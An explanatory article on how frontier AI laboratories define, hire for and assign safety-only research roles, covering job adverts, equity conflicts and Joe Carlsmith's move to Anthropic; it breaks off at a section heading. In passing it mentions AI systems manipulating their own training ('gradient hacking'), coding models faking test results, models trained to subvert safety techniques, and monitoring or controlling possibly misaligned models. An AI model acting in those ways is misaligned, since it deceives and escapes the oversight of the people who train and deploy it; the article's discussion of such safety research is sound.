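# How frontier AI laboratories accommodate staff who will work only on safety

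## Safety work, capability work and work that is both

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading examples, and Meta and xAI also train such models. Some of the people these companies employ to work on safety take the job on the understanding that they will work only on safety and will not help make models more capable or ship products. Such a job is a safety-only role, whether the understanding rests on a contract, a job description or only custom.

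The arrangement depends on telling kinds of work apart. Capability work aims to make models able to do more, and it includes scaling, which is training with more computing power and data. Product work turns a model into something the company sells or releases. Safety work aims to keep models from causing harm. Much of it is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. One piece of work can be several of these things at once. A method, dataset or tool made for safety is dual-use if it also makes models more capable or easier to sell.

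### How a laboratory makes a model

Turning raw data into a product takes four steps. In pretraining, engineers train a neural network on huge amounts of text until it can predict what comes next. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the company's strategy, this gives the network broad representations and the ability to simulate many kinds of character.

Post-training turns that network into an assistant. Staff show the model good answers to copy (supervised fine-tuning), or let it attempt tasks and reward the better attempts (reinforcement learning). If the reward comes from people's judgements of which answer is better, the method is called preference learning. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

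Staff evaluate the model during training, and more intensively towards the end. Some measure how well it writes code or reasons. Others run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it can do things that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon. For release, product and infrastructure engineers put the finished model on servers, add filters and monitoring, and connect it to an app or a search engine.

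Roughly, a pretraining group is responsible for the first of these steps, a post-training group for the next, and product groups for the release, while evaluators are spread across safety and capability teams. Safety staff can work on any of these steps. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, gave an example from pretraining in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as able as people across most intellectual work.) Researchers once wanted to add texts about alignment to the training data so that models would become better assistants for alignment research. Opinion has since shifted towards filtering such texts out, partly to keep models from adopting the persona of a malicious AI.

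Shah also explained why safety staff find it hard to work separately from everyone else. A company has to produce one set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it on one serving system, which together must meet perhaps a hundred constraints, such as following instructions, behaving safely, running fast and speaking many languages. Changing the process to improve safety unexpectedly changes something else. So a researcher who wants a safety technique inside the model has to work with the people improving everything else about it, and show them that the technique won't harm their part.

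### Three kinds of safety team

The term "safety team" can cover three different jobs. Long-term alignment researchers study how to keep control of systems more capable than any that exist now. Dangerous-capability evaluators test whether models could do severe harm and advise on how to respond. Safeguards staff keep current products from behaving badly or helping users who mean harm.

Google DeepMind places part of its safety work in its AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), a job advert, gives the team's aim as reducing existential and catastrophic risk from AGI and eventually from superintelligence. When it recruited for ASAT in February 2025, Google DeepMind described two themes, alignment research and Frontier Safety. The second develops and carries out the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks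 from its models. ASAT therefore contains both long-term researchers and evaluators. Google DeepMind made a similar distinction in an advert for risk-assessment engineers, which said that the assessors handle the near future while their colleagues in ASAT work on systems further off.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team is accountable for the safety and fairness of the latest Gemini models (*Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, 2026). Its members do post-training, and the Gemini app, the cloud service and Google Search adopt the technology they develop. Google asked applicants for significant post-training experience and listed experience in safety, fairness and alignment only as an advantage. The duties include making Gemini "safe, maximally helpful" and constructing "entirely new capabilities" where the team finds gaps. The last phrase may refer only to new safety behaviours, but an applicant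 who wants a safety-only role would want to ask about it before accepting the job.

The line between safety and capability work has also moved at Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that ASAT had historically avoided Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. Now a subteam called Deep Alignment works closely with Gemini teams to get its projects into production. Shah and Farquhar reason that today's models probably resemble the systems that will soon speed up AI research, so progress in aligning today's models should carry over to those systems. They also want to be ready in case near-future Gemini models drive that research themselves. On the Gemini side, Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) describes someone who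 will ship training recipes for Gemini while working with both ASAT and the Gemini post-training organisation. The two teams still have different missions but increasingly work on the same training pipeline.

Anthropic's research pages list Alignment, Interpretability and a Frontier Red Team separately. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI systems to find out what they can currently do. The Alignment team both trains and tests Claude, the company's model, so a researcher comparing job offers can't infer much from the word "alignment" in a team's name.

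### Why some staff decline capability work, and why companies hire them anyway

The objection to scaling is roughly that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and capability work brings them closer, leaving less time to find out. A person who believes this has a reason not to contribute to capability work, even at a company with good intentions. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, followed this argument to the point of resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", AP reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

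Anthropic wrote in 2023 that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless, and that it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress. It trains frontier models anyway because it believes that some safety problems may arise only in near-human-level systems and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who want to study a model's internals or retrain it also need deeper access than outside users of a finished model have. In July 2026, Google DeepMind similarly offered recruits access to frontier models, information about how the company made them, and a lot of computing power.

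That explains why an objector might join. Shah goes further and calls company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in what is done technically to make AI systems safe. He leads such a team, which is a reason to discount his view a little. Critics argue that these teams do harm by making the whole enterprise look respectable.

The company's motives are clearer. It needs safety work to launch its models. Google DeepMind, in *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), says this work aims to "de-risk model launches" by building defences against misuse in areas such as cyberattack and chemical or biological weapons. Skilled people are also scarce. Shah guessed in early 2025 that, for modest increases, a given percentage of extra staff would help his team about ten times as much as the same percentage of extra computing power. Companies also worry about what their own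 employees think of them. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that outside pressure succeeds partly because a company will struggle to hire and keep talent if its staff conclude that they work for the bad guys. That worry gives a safety-only researcher some bargaining power, but only while the company believes that others would follow if they left.

### Anthropic's division of its research

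*Core views on AI safety* contains one of the few published attempts by a laboratory to sort its own research. Anthropic uses three categories:

- **Capabilities** is research to make AI systems generally better at any sort of task. Making language models more efficient counts, and so does improving reinforcement learning algorithms.
- **Alignment capabilities** is research on new algorithms for training systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and more reliable. The examples include RLHF, debate (in which AI systems argue against each other) and Constitutional AI, a method that replaces much of the human feedback in training with feedback from AI.
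- **Alignment science** is research on whether systems really are aligned and how well the training techniques work. It includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to expose its failures.

Anthropic compares alignment capabilities research, which builds algorithms, to a blue team, and alignment science, which tries to expose the limits of those algorithms, to a red team. It acknowledges that some work, such as research on honesty, falls on the border between the two.

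Work that is both safety and capability work is awkward for a safety-only role. Anthropic said it found the division into categories useful partly because people kept arguing over whether RLHF, which makes money, was "really" safety research. It argued that it was, for several reasons. RLHF laid the foundation for later methods such as Constitutional AI. Work of this kind makes models more honest and easier to correct, and so better able to help with alignment research. Developers may also invest more in alignment if they see that it makes models more valuable.

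These are decent reasons to think RLHF helped safety. They don't show how much it helped capabilities, though the reason about commercial value practically implies that it did. The category's definition includes "helpful" alongside "honest" and "harmless", and a more helpful model is a better product. A researcher who told Anthropic "I will do safety but not capabilities" would have ruled out the capabilities category without settling whether they would work in this one, which is the harder case.

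### Three tests for sorting a task

Safety research is hard to recognise by its methods because capability research uses mostly the same ones. Shah told Wiblin that everyday alignment research, which involves finding and fixing what is going wrong with models, looks "very, very, very similar to capabilities research". The two are even harder for outsiders to tell apart. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points to ways to detect computing power and to distinguish training from ordinary use, but warns that separating safety research from capability research is harder and that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

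So it is better to classify work by its purpose, its users and its effects. Under the *purpose test*, a task is safety work if people do it to reduce harm. The *user test* depends on who uses the output: safety researchers, the people training the next model, or the people selling it. Under the *performance test*, a task is capability work if its result improves a model's general performance. Here are the results for six common tasks.

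| Task | Purpose | Who uses the output | Raises general performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Safety | Safety researchers, and now product safeguards | Rarely by itself |
| Reward model | Mixed | Post-training teams | Yes, if it rewards helpfulness |
| Coding benchmark | Mixed | Anyone who trains or assesses coding models | No, but it gives trainers a target |
| Jailbreak filter | Safety | Product teams | No |
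| Training environment | Mixed | Post-training teams | Often |
| Pre-release report | Safety | Executives, regulators, the public | No |

Interpretability looks like the clearest case of pure safety work, though that description fitted it better in 2023 than it does now. Anthropic then hoped to audit a network much as programmers review code, and to catch models that only appear safe in tests. Google DeepMind later set up an applied interpretability team to make models safer in production. One of its founders had already worked with Gemini Safety on enforcing present-day policies, and had solved awkward infrastructure problems in a way that later projects could reuse. The technique that team most often mentions is the probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. A probe does not change the model's behaviour, so it does not improve general performance. Scientific findings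 are harder to confine to safety. Anthropic reported finding a mechanism behind a significant fraction of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and capability researchers could presumably use that finding too.

A reward model stands in for a human judge by scoring answers during reinforcement learning. Whether it is safety work depends on what it scores. A reward model that penalises dangerous advice is a safety tool, while one that prefers clear and correct answers improves the product, and in practice staff may want both from the same training run. Training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks under a scoring rule, are even harder to classify. Anthropic's Alignment team builds them for training Claude. If a researcher makes one that penalises a coding model for faking its test results, the purpose test counts it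 as safety work because the aim is honesty. The other two tests count it as capability work, because the output goes straight into a commercial model and will probably give customers a better programmer.

A coding benchmark does not change a model by itself, so the disagreement is about how people use it. One person might build it to learn whether AI can automate AI research, which would be a danger sign, while someone else uses it to choose between training runs. Laboratories have competed on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Measuring capability can still have a safety purpose. Members of ASAT worked with the research organisation Epoch on a way to combine many benchmarks into one measure of overall capability, and Shah and Farquhar say their main motive was to spot an acceleration in AI progress. Epoch now uses the method for its public index, which anyone can use for any purpose.

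Launch support is work by safety staff that a particular release needs, such as building jailbreak filters and writing pre-release reports. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions, and a jailbreak filter catches such prompts or the answers to them. If the filter sits outside the model, engineers can update it without changing the weights. The filter is part of a product, but it does not improve general performance and may reduce it by blocking harmless requests, which is why Google asks its mitigations staff to preserve beneficial uses. A pre-release report describes what testing found before a launch. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro drew on ASAT's research into stealth and into how legible a model's written reasoning is. Writing the report did not make Gemini more capable, but it was part of releasing the model responsibly.

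Of the three tests, purpose is the easiest to satisfy and so the weakest protection. In its document, Anthropic justifies even its capability research partly by the models it supplies for alignment research, and by that standard almost nothing at the company would fail. Which of the other two tests matters more depends on what the researcher objects to. Someone who fears faster progress should care more about the performance test, and can write launch reports with a clearer conscience. The user test matters more if the researcher does not want to help the company make money, in which case working on the jailbreak filter is worse than working on many academic-looking projects with some capability value.

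The performance test is attractive because it might be possible to measure. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) starts from the view that capability and alignment are "not canonically distinguishable", and proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with general capability, $\hat{\rho}_{proj}$, is at or below a ceiling, $\bar{\rho}$. A correlation of zero would mean pure safety progress. The ceiling is set safely below a critical value, $\rho_{crit}$, which rises when deployment is far off because a project's contribution to capabilities then does less damage. This approach sensibly treats the difference between safety and capability work as a matter of degree.

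*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, illustrates how hard it is to get that number. For the R-Judge benchmark, the auditors checked how well scores tracked a separate measure of misaligned behaviour across 20 models, after adjusting for general capability. The correlation was +0.37 when they scored R-Judge by specificity, which rewards a model for not raising false alarms. It was +0.04 when they used balanced accuracy, which also gives credit for catching real dangers. On a common panel of 18 models, the correlation was −0.46 when they scored by recall alone (the share of real dangers caught). If the choice of metric can change the sign of the correlation for a finished benchmark tested on many models, a manager is unlikely to get a trustworthy figure for one employee's half-planned project.

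All three tests also cover only direct effects. A filter that lets a company launch sooner may bring in revenue that pays for the next, larger model. Counting such effects properly requires estimating what would have happened if the person had not done the work. Without that estimate, counting every indirect effect would mean that no job at a laboratory is safety-only.

### Four forms of accommodation

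Because it is so uncertain which work counts as safety and which as capability, it matters a great deal who decides the doubtful cases and whether the answer can change after the researcher has joined. Companies can accommodate an objector in four ways, which differ mainly on these two points.

A *written right* to refuse lets an employee decline a project on moral grounds without penalty. It is the strongest form of accommodation because a manager can override it only by breaking a written rule. How well it protects the employee still depends on the wording. A right to refuse "capability work", for example, gives little protection if the company classifies reward models as safety work. Google's adverts for the ASAT research engineer, the two Gemini Safety posts and the frontier safety mitigations engineer contain no such right.

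A *job description* defines what the employee is there to do. The ASAT advert suits an objector fairly well, since it describes the team's purpose as addressing catastrophic risk and lists research on alignment, control and interpretability. An assignment to pretraining would look odd under this description. But the advert also lists working with product teams to make sure they adopt the research correctly, so an employee could not use it to refuse a request from the Gemini app team.

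*Team custom* can protect people better than either of these in daily life, but it can also disappear without an announcement. In February 2025 Shah wrote that ASAT generally did not assign people to topics. Members chose their own projects if they could persuade him that the work had a decent route to impact and could find enough collaborators, though Frontier Safety involved more assignment. Anyone could object to a project and get a hearing. The applied interpretability team gave its recruits less autonomy and warned that it might ask them to apply known techniques to short-term needs, but it promised that its leaders would choose such projects for their value to AGI safety rather than for commercial reasons. By July 2026 the custom had changed, though nobody had broken a promise. In a footnote about fitting the team around the people it hires, Google DeepMind was telling applicants that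 it had less flexibility than before because ASAT had taken on more ongoing responsibilities.

The remaining option is to leave, which any employee can do and some safety staff have done. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* covered the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research, in February 2026. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, also resigned. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as blaming the industry's culture more than any specific rule. Leaving ends a researcher's own part in the work, but it also ends their access to the models and their say over how colleagues use what they built, a serious loss for someone who joined to get both.

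## How laboratories hire people into safety-only roles

A candidate for a safety-only role is best placed to set its terms before accepting the job. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all recruit openly for safety work and are fairly candid about what it involves. However, two hiring posts from Google DeepMind, an Anthropic advert for alignment researchers and five OpenAI adverts for safety researchers contain no commitment to keep the successful applicant off capability work. Companies don't publish their employment contracts, so someone may have negotiated such a commitment without it becoming public.

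Few employers in any industry advertise what a recruit won't have to do, so the lack of such a statement in a laboratory's job advertisement is poor evidence that its managers move people around freely. But candidates have to work out from the listed duties how close the job will bring them to capability and product work, and some of these jobs come very close.

### Google DeepMind's screen for "mission alignment"

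ASAT, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, selects members partly for their beliefs. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say they want people who accept that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it. They call this "mission alignment" and admit that it is hard to judge from a CV. Applicants whose past jobs don't show it have to explain why they want to move into the field.

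Hiring usually takes at least a couple of months. Applicants send a CV and, ideally, a blunt note with a paragraph each on why they would fit and why they want to join. Those who pass have a short screening interview, without the programming puzzles that many technology companies set. A fairly small number go on to about four remote interviews on a range of topics, and a very small number then have team-matching interviews.

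In February 2025 Shah gave applicants an example of a conceptual question, which was whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training process would "gradient hack", meaning manipulate that process to influence what it becomes. He said there was no correct answer and that candidates could ask what the term meant, because he wanted to see how they thought about a confusing question. He did not expect them to have read hundreds of posts about alignment. Research scientists did not need a PhD if they showed comparable skill.

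ASAT's engineering interviews now allow unlimited help from AI coding agents. Farquhar and Shah care mostly about how productive a recruit will be with strong tools, and they expect most candidates who choose not to use the agents to fail. Someone who avoids commercial AI on principle would therefore struggle to join ASAT, even though it is one of the teams most worried about AI.

A person can believe in the mission, accept everything on Farquhar and Shah's list, and still be happy to improve Gemini. The screen probably helps people who object to capability work indirectly, since colleagues who share the worry are more likely to understand a refusal. But ASAT also wants people who "put the needs of the team first", and those needs are changing. Farquhar and Shah expect a growing share of the team's effort to go into putting its research into practice. Much of that will be the Deep Alignment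 subteam's work with Gemini and work on control, which means preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned. Someone who joins in 2026 is more likely to work near production than someone who joined in 2025, and team matching is a good time to ask how close to production a role would be.

Farquhar and Shah say the team also prefers producing knowledge to advocacy. For example, its members studied when it is risky to train on a model's written reasoning, and chose not to build demonstrations of that training going wrong. OpenAI was recruiting for nearly the opposite in its job listing *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, which includes crafting "compelling, reality-anchored demos" of how AI systems can go wrong as one line of work. The OpenAI team's mandate is to understand risks from future AGI long before they can cause harm, so on paper it is further from products than most of the company's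 safety work. A researcher who hopes to slow the industry by alarming people might prefer the OpenAI job, provided the company lets them publish the results.

### Anthropic's alignment advert

Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which was online in January 2026, describes mostly research that someone who will work only on safety could do in good conscience. Staff test Anthropic's safety techniques by training models to subvert them. They also build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw for others to study, and run experiments on AI debate.

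Some of the listed topics are harder to classify. Alignment assessments support launches, since they include testing models before deployment and writing safety cases, which are arguments that the risk from a misaligned model is acceptably low. Automated alignment research means building and aligning a system that can speed up alignment research, and such a system would presumably be good at other AI research too, because the everyday methods are similar. The researchers also often work with Anthropic's Fine-Tuning team.

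Anthropic looks for people who "pick up slack, even if it goes outside your job description". Many employers want this, and it may only mean tasks like fixing a colleague's broken code. But it is awkward for someone who relies on a job description to keep them off capability work, because by agreeing to it they accept in advance that the description doesn't limit what they can be asked to do.

Anthropic's general description of the company also presents safety work and other research together. It describes itself as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". It says its research continues directions that its people pursued before founding the company, and lists GPT-3 and scaling laws alongside interpretability and learning from human preferences. GPT-3 was a major advance in capability, and scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more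 data and computing power.

Other safety jobs at Anthropic are probably easier to keep separate from training. In *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company was recruiting analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. A weapons expert is less likely than a machine-learning engineer to be asked to help with the next training run. But the work supports products, so it would count as product work under the user test.

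### OpenAI's safety jobs and the pull of deployment

OpenAI's adverts from June to September 2026 place safety researchers at almost every stage of making a model. An objector has most reason to examine *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, whose team aims to build "safer, more capable base models", the models that pretraining produces. The recruit will curate training data, explore new architectures and add safety-oriented loss functions, which are the formulas that training tries to minimise. All the listed duties concern safety, so "more capable" may be little more than recruiting language. Taken literally, though, the phrase makes the job capability work under the performance test. OpenAI also wants experience in developing or scaling pretraining architectures, as a capability team would.

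Other safety jobs are tied to products. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* combines research projects of three to six months with shorter "deployment sprints". The team builds systems that review the code and monitor the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and uses what those systems catch to train later models. OpenAI wants recruits who "see safety and usefulness as coupled goals". That attitude is sensible for someone who builds monitors for a commercial product, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that more useful models bring a catastrophe closer.

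OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role covers work on making models follow users' intent and admit their mistakes. In one method, called confessions, a model learns to report the shortcomings of an answer it has just given. Recruits put successful techniques into training and deployment and collaborate with "product-facing teams". The team works on both honest reporting, which is clearly a safety aim, and instruction following, which customers also pay for.

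Safety tools can also support capability training without changing the model. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, the company uses the team's monitors on its largest reinforcement learning runs. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Monitoring for misbehaviour doesn't by itself raise performance, but it may make managers more comfortable running larger training jobs.

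OpenAI asks for a safety background in some safety roles but not others. Applicants for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a job on the Preparedness team, should have at least two years in AI safety and enthusiasm for the long-term problem. OpenAI describes reducing frontier risks as "paramount" to its ability to continue deploying models safely. Applicants for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* need no previous safety or alignment experience, and OpenAI welcomes people who have only recently realised that the area matters. New hires will work closely with capabilities staff to put safety measures into large-scale training, and the team wants to reduce severe accidents while keeping agents effective and autonomous.

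The table compares the Anthropic job with OpenAI's five. All six come with equity.

| Job | Salary, thousands of dollars | Safety background sought | Contact with training or products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | 315–340 | Some familiarity | Assessments before deployment |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | 250–445 | Optional | Puts techniques into training and deployment |
| OpenAI, Alignment Oversight | 250–445 | Optional | Deployment sprints |
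| OpenAI, Pretraining Safety | 295–445 | None listed | Pretraining data and architectures |
| OpenAI, Agent Safety | 380–500 | None needed | Trains agents with capabilities staff |
| OpenAI, Frontier Risk Mitigations | 295–445 | Two years or more | Safeguards for deployed models |

The best-paid job explicitly requires no safety background and involves partnering with capabilities staff. One advert doesn't establish a pattern. The pay is probably high because people who can train agents are in demand everywhere, so OpenAI has to match what they could earn doing capability work. An objector who joins that team may find that few colleagues share the objection.

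### Fellowships as a way in

A fellowship can come closer to a safety-only role than a staff job does. Anthropic runs a four-month safety research programme in which fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. They aim to produce a public result, such as a paper. Someone without access to the company's training systems can't easily end up improving its next model, even if a manager wants them to. However, anyone can use the public results, including capability researchers.

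For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. It selected them through references, technical assessments and a research discussion, then matched them with projects and mentors. It wanted people motivated to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and did not require research experience. Over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers.

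Anthropic's fellowship is also a recruiting channel. The company looks for fellows who would be interested in a full-time job there, and over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received an offer, though Anthropic doesn't guarantee one. A fellow who accepts gives up the separation from the company that made the fellowship attractive, but four months of working with its researchers should give them a good idea of what to ask before accepting.

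OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot fellowship on 6 April for external researchers, engineers and practitioners, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, oversight of agents and severe misuse. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI posted the announcement hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The timing looks bad, but OpenAI had probably begun planning the fellowship before the article appeared.

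Google DeepMind's staff do some of this less formally. Shah wrote in February 2025 that around ten members of ASAT had supervised about 50 outside researchers over the previous year, resulting in about 25 papers. He often steered work that didn't need a laboratory's resources towards these collaborations. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list of programmes on a personal website, includes an Anthropic Residency, which is a paid research placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

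### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team investigating big questions about advanced AI. He left at the end of October 2025 and was due to join Anthropic in mid-November to help design Claude's constitution (more generally, a "model spec"), the document that sets out how the model should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained the decision at length and was unusually blunt about Anthropic.

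He thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try. He also expected to worry more about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, and thought he might push harder than the company for regulation.

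Explaining why he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith said he thought the company probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most advanced models, show the public credible evidence of danger and set an example for the industry. He judged that these benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to racing and faster progress, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He did not think the company's overall effect settled whether to work there, and he cared more about whether his own work would do good.

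Carlsmith himself raised the main objection to this. To a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful organisation does harm. He answered that a particular person's work can push in a better direction, though one has to check each case and allow for bias. That is plausible, but it makes the definition of the job very important, because the reason for treating someone as an exception disappears if the company later moves them to ordinary work.

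Carlsmith also had doubts about the value of the job, because most of the danger from misalignment may come from models that disobey their constitution, in which case writing a better one won't help much. He gave that argument some weight but still thought the work worth trying. He also considered the view that people worried about AI should work outside the companies to restrain its development. He agreed that restraint was extremely important but wanted investment in technical safety too, partly because a pause is only useful if someone uses it to learn how to make AI safe.

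Before starting, he spent a fair amount of time working out terms for his public writing. Anthropic has to approve anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he informally tells the communications team what he plans to publish on AI. Losing the ability to write as he wanted would be a strong reason for him to leave. If he concluded that joining had been a mistake, he hoped to admit it and go, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

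Only the arrangement about writing was an agreement with Anthropic. The rest were his own resolutions, and he named no specific act by the company that would make him resign. Because he published these resolutions, other people can still hold him to them.

Carlsmith's case is a better example of how to negotiate a role than of how to stay strictly within safety. In his post, he didn't promise never to do capability work. He was open to other jobs at Anthropic if this one didn't suit him, though his examples were all close to safety, such as modelling threats and studying the welfare of AI systems. He thought parts of the safety community had been too wary of safety work that speeds up capabilities. Some of his own work would also count as product work under the user test, because a constitution shapes Anthropic's product.

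### Whether safety staff should hold equity

Equity is a share of the company, which employees usually earn by staying for a set period (vesting). Safety staff may have to conclude that a model is too dangerous to train further or release, and if they hold equity, that conclusion could cost them a lot of money.

A reader commented on Carlsmith's post that someone who evaluates Claude's character should make sure they won't lose huge sums if the evaluation turns out badly. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would go far towards removing it. But he decided to accept the equity for now, because he wanted to be able to donate, as well as to have security, help his family and fund his own projects later. He left open the option of giving it up if his role or the situation changed.

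An Anthropic employee who held equity gave a firmer defense of holding it. They said they hadn't noticed it affecting them when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and that their friends, their status and their wish not to upset people seemed much larger sources of bias. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one. That seems right to me, and it is why other professions have rules about conflicts of interest instead of relying on self-knowledge. The social pressures are also real, but they don't reduce the financial one.

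Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict either. Another Anthropic employee, who had helped colleagues plan their donations, said that the company matches equity donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their holding, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. A researcher who plans to donate shares still wants them to be worth as much as possible, perhaps more so because the cause seems to deserve it.

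A safety researcher who holds equity may persuade more colleagues to delay a launch by pointing out that the delay will cost all of them money, the researcher included. Outsiders can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, so they have better reason to trust someone with no financial stake in it.

Carlsmith distinguished several policies that people often confuse. A company could pay everyone in cash, pay only safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay level with everyone else's, or pay safety staff less. People could also pressure safety staff to turn down equity voluntarily. He noted that lower pay would make safety jobs less attractive to good researchers who care about both safety and money. Cash of equal value avoids that problem and removes the direct stake in the share price, so it is the best of these options for safety staff. None of the six Anthropic and OpenAI adverts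 mentions the option of taking cash instead of equity, so candidates who want it will have to ask.

### What to settle before signing

The job adverts from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI don't show how Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Safe Superintelligence (a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) treat safety staff. Candidates at these four companies should ask the same questions and get the answers in writing where possible.

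- Who will manage the job, and who manages that person? Google DeepMind tells applicants that Shah leads ASAT. The Anthropic advert and OpenAI's five give no manager's name. The candidate should also find out who decides whether a doubtful task counts as safety work, and whether that person is responsible for a launch date.

- How much of the year will go on launches? "Deployment sprints" could mean two weeks or six months. A candidate can ask what the last person in the job did during the most recent release, and whether they could decline to put their name to a safety report they disagreed with.

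- Can the company move the holder to other work? In OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, the company says that the alignment team's priorities change with "organizational needs", among other things. A useful clause would require the employee's written consent before any move to work whose main aim is to improve a model's general performance. It should give examples, because the company and the employee may classify a reward model differently, and it should cover what happens if the team closes.

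- What happens to the equity if the employee leaves over a matter of conscience? The candidate needs to know when it vests, when they can sell it and whether they can take cash instead. Carlsmith's plan to stay financially comfortable with leaving is sensible for anyone whose last resort is to resign.

- What can the employee publish, and who decides? OpenAI expects publishable research "when results advance the broader science of alignment", which leaves open who judges that and whether an embarrassing result would qualify. Carlsmith's division between writing about his own work and writing about everything else is a good starting point. The terms should also cover speech after leaving. Anthropic once had secret non-disparagement agreements, which Carlsmith criticised, though it has since dropped them and stopped enforcing the old ones. Public attention to AI risk surged within days of Jacob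 Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe. A candidate who might one day want to do the same should ask to see the exit paperwork before joining.

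## Assigning projects, and declining them

After a researcher joins, an understanding that they will work only on safety depends on who picks their projects and what happens when they decline one. Rohin Shah has given the most detailed public account of how a safety team picks projects, based on ASAT at Google DeepMind.

### Project choice at Google DeepMind

In 2025 ASAT's members could choose their own projects if they persuaded Shah and found collaborators, though Frontier Safety assigned more of its tasks. This freedom suits staff who will work only on safety, because they rarely have to refuse a project. The need for collaborators limits it, because a researcher whose idea attracts nobody has to join a colleague's project. If most colleagues move towards improving Gemini, there will be fewer safety projects to join, even if no manager ordered the change.

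Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, through his formal authority, his arguments and other people's deference, though he called the figure completely made up. He preferred fairly obvious work that would improve safety a good deal if done well, which he called roofshots, to the pursuit of breakthroughs. He listed six things he hoped the team would finish by the end of 2025, and guessed that it would manage four or five. The list included a roadmap for AGI safety and a demonstration that debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic task, and nothing on it aimed to make Gemini generally more capable.

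Shah once thought the team should do whatever seemed most important, but by 2025 he wanted each project to use at least one of the team's two advantages. The first was that Google DeepMind could eventually build the results into its own practice. The second was access to things outsiders lack, such as the weights of the best models, large amounts of computing power and confidential knowledge of the research frontier. The difference matters to staff who will work only on safety. Research chosen for its eventual use inside the company is likely to end up with the people who train or sell Gemini, while a study that only needs a large model may never leave the safety team.

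Good ideas that used neither advantage could go to the team's outside collaborators, or to MATS, a programme that pairs newer safety researchers with experienced ones. Farquhar and Shah still encouraged this in July 2026, saying that some projects are better done outside a laboratory. Mentoring lets someone in a safety-only role pursue work that the company doesn't need, though it doesn't change what the company needs from them during the rest of the week.

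When Farquhar and Shah said in July 2026 that ASAT has less flexibility than it used to, they were talking about fitting the team around the people it hires, which is not quite the same as letting members choose their projects. They also said that most of what Shah had written in 2025 about how the team thinks about research still held, so members can probably still choose their projects to some extent. But they expect the team's control measures to become essential to safety soon, and once the company relies on a monitor, somebody has to maintain it, even if no one would have chosen that job.

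### Project choice at Anthropic and OpenAI

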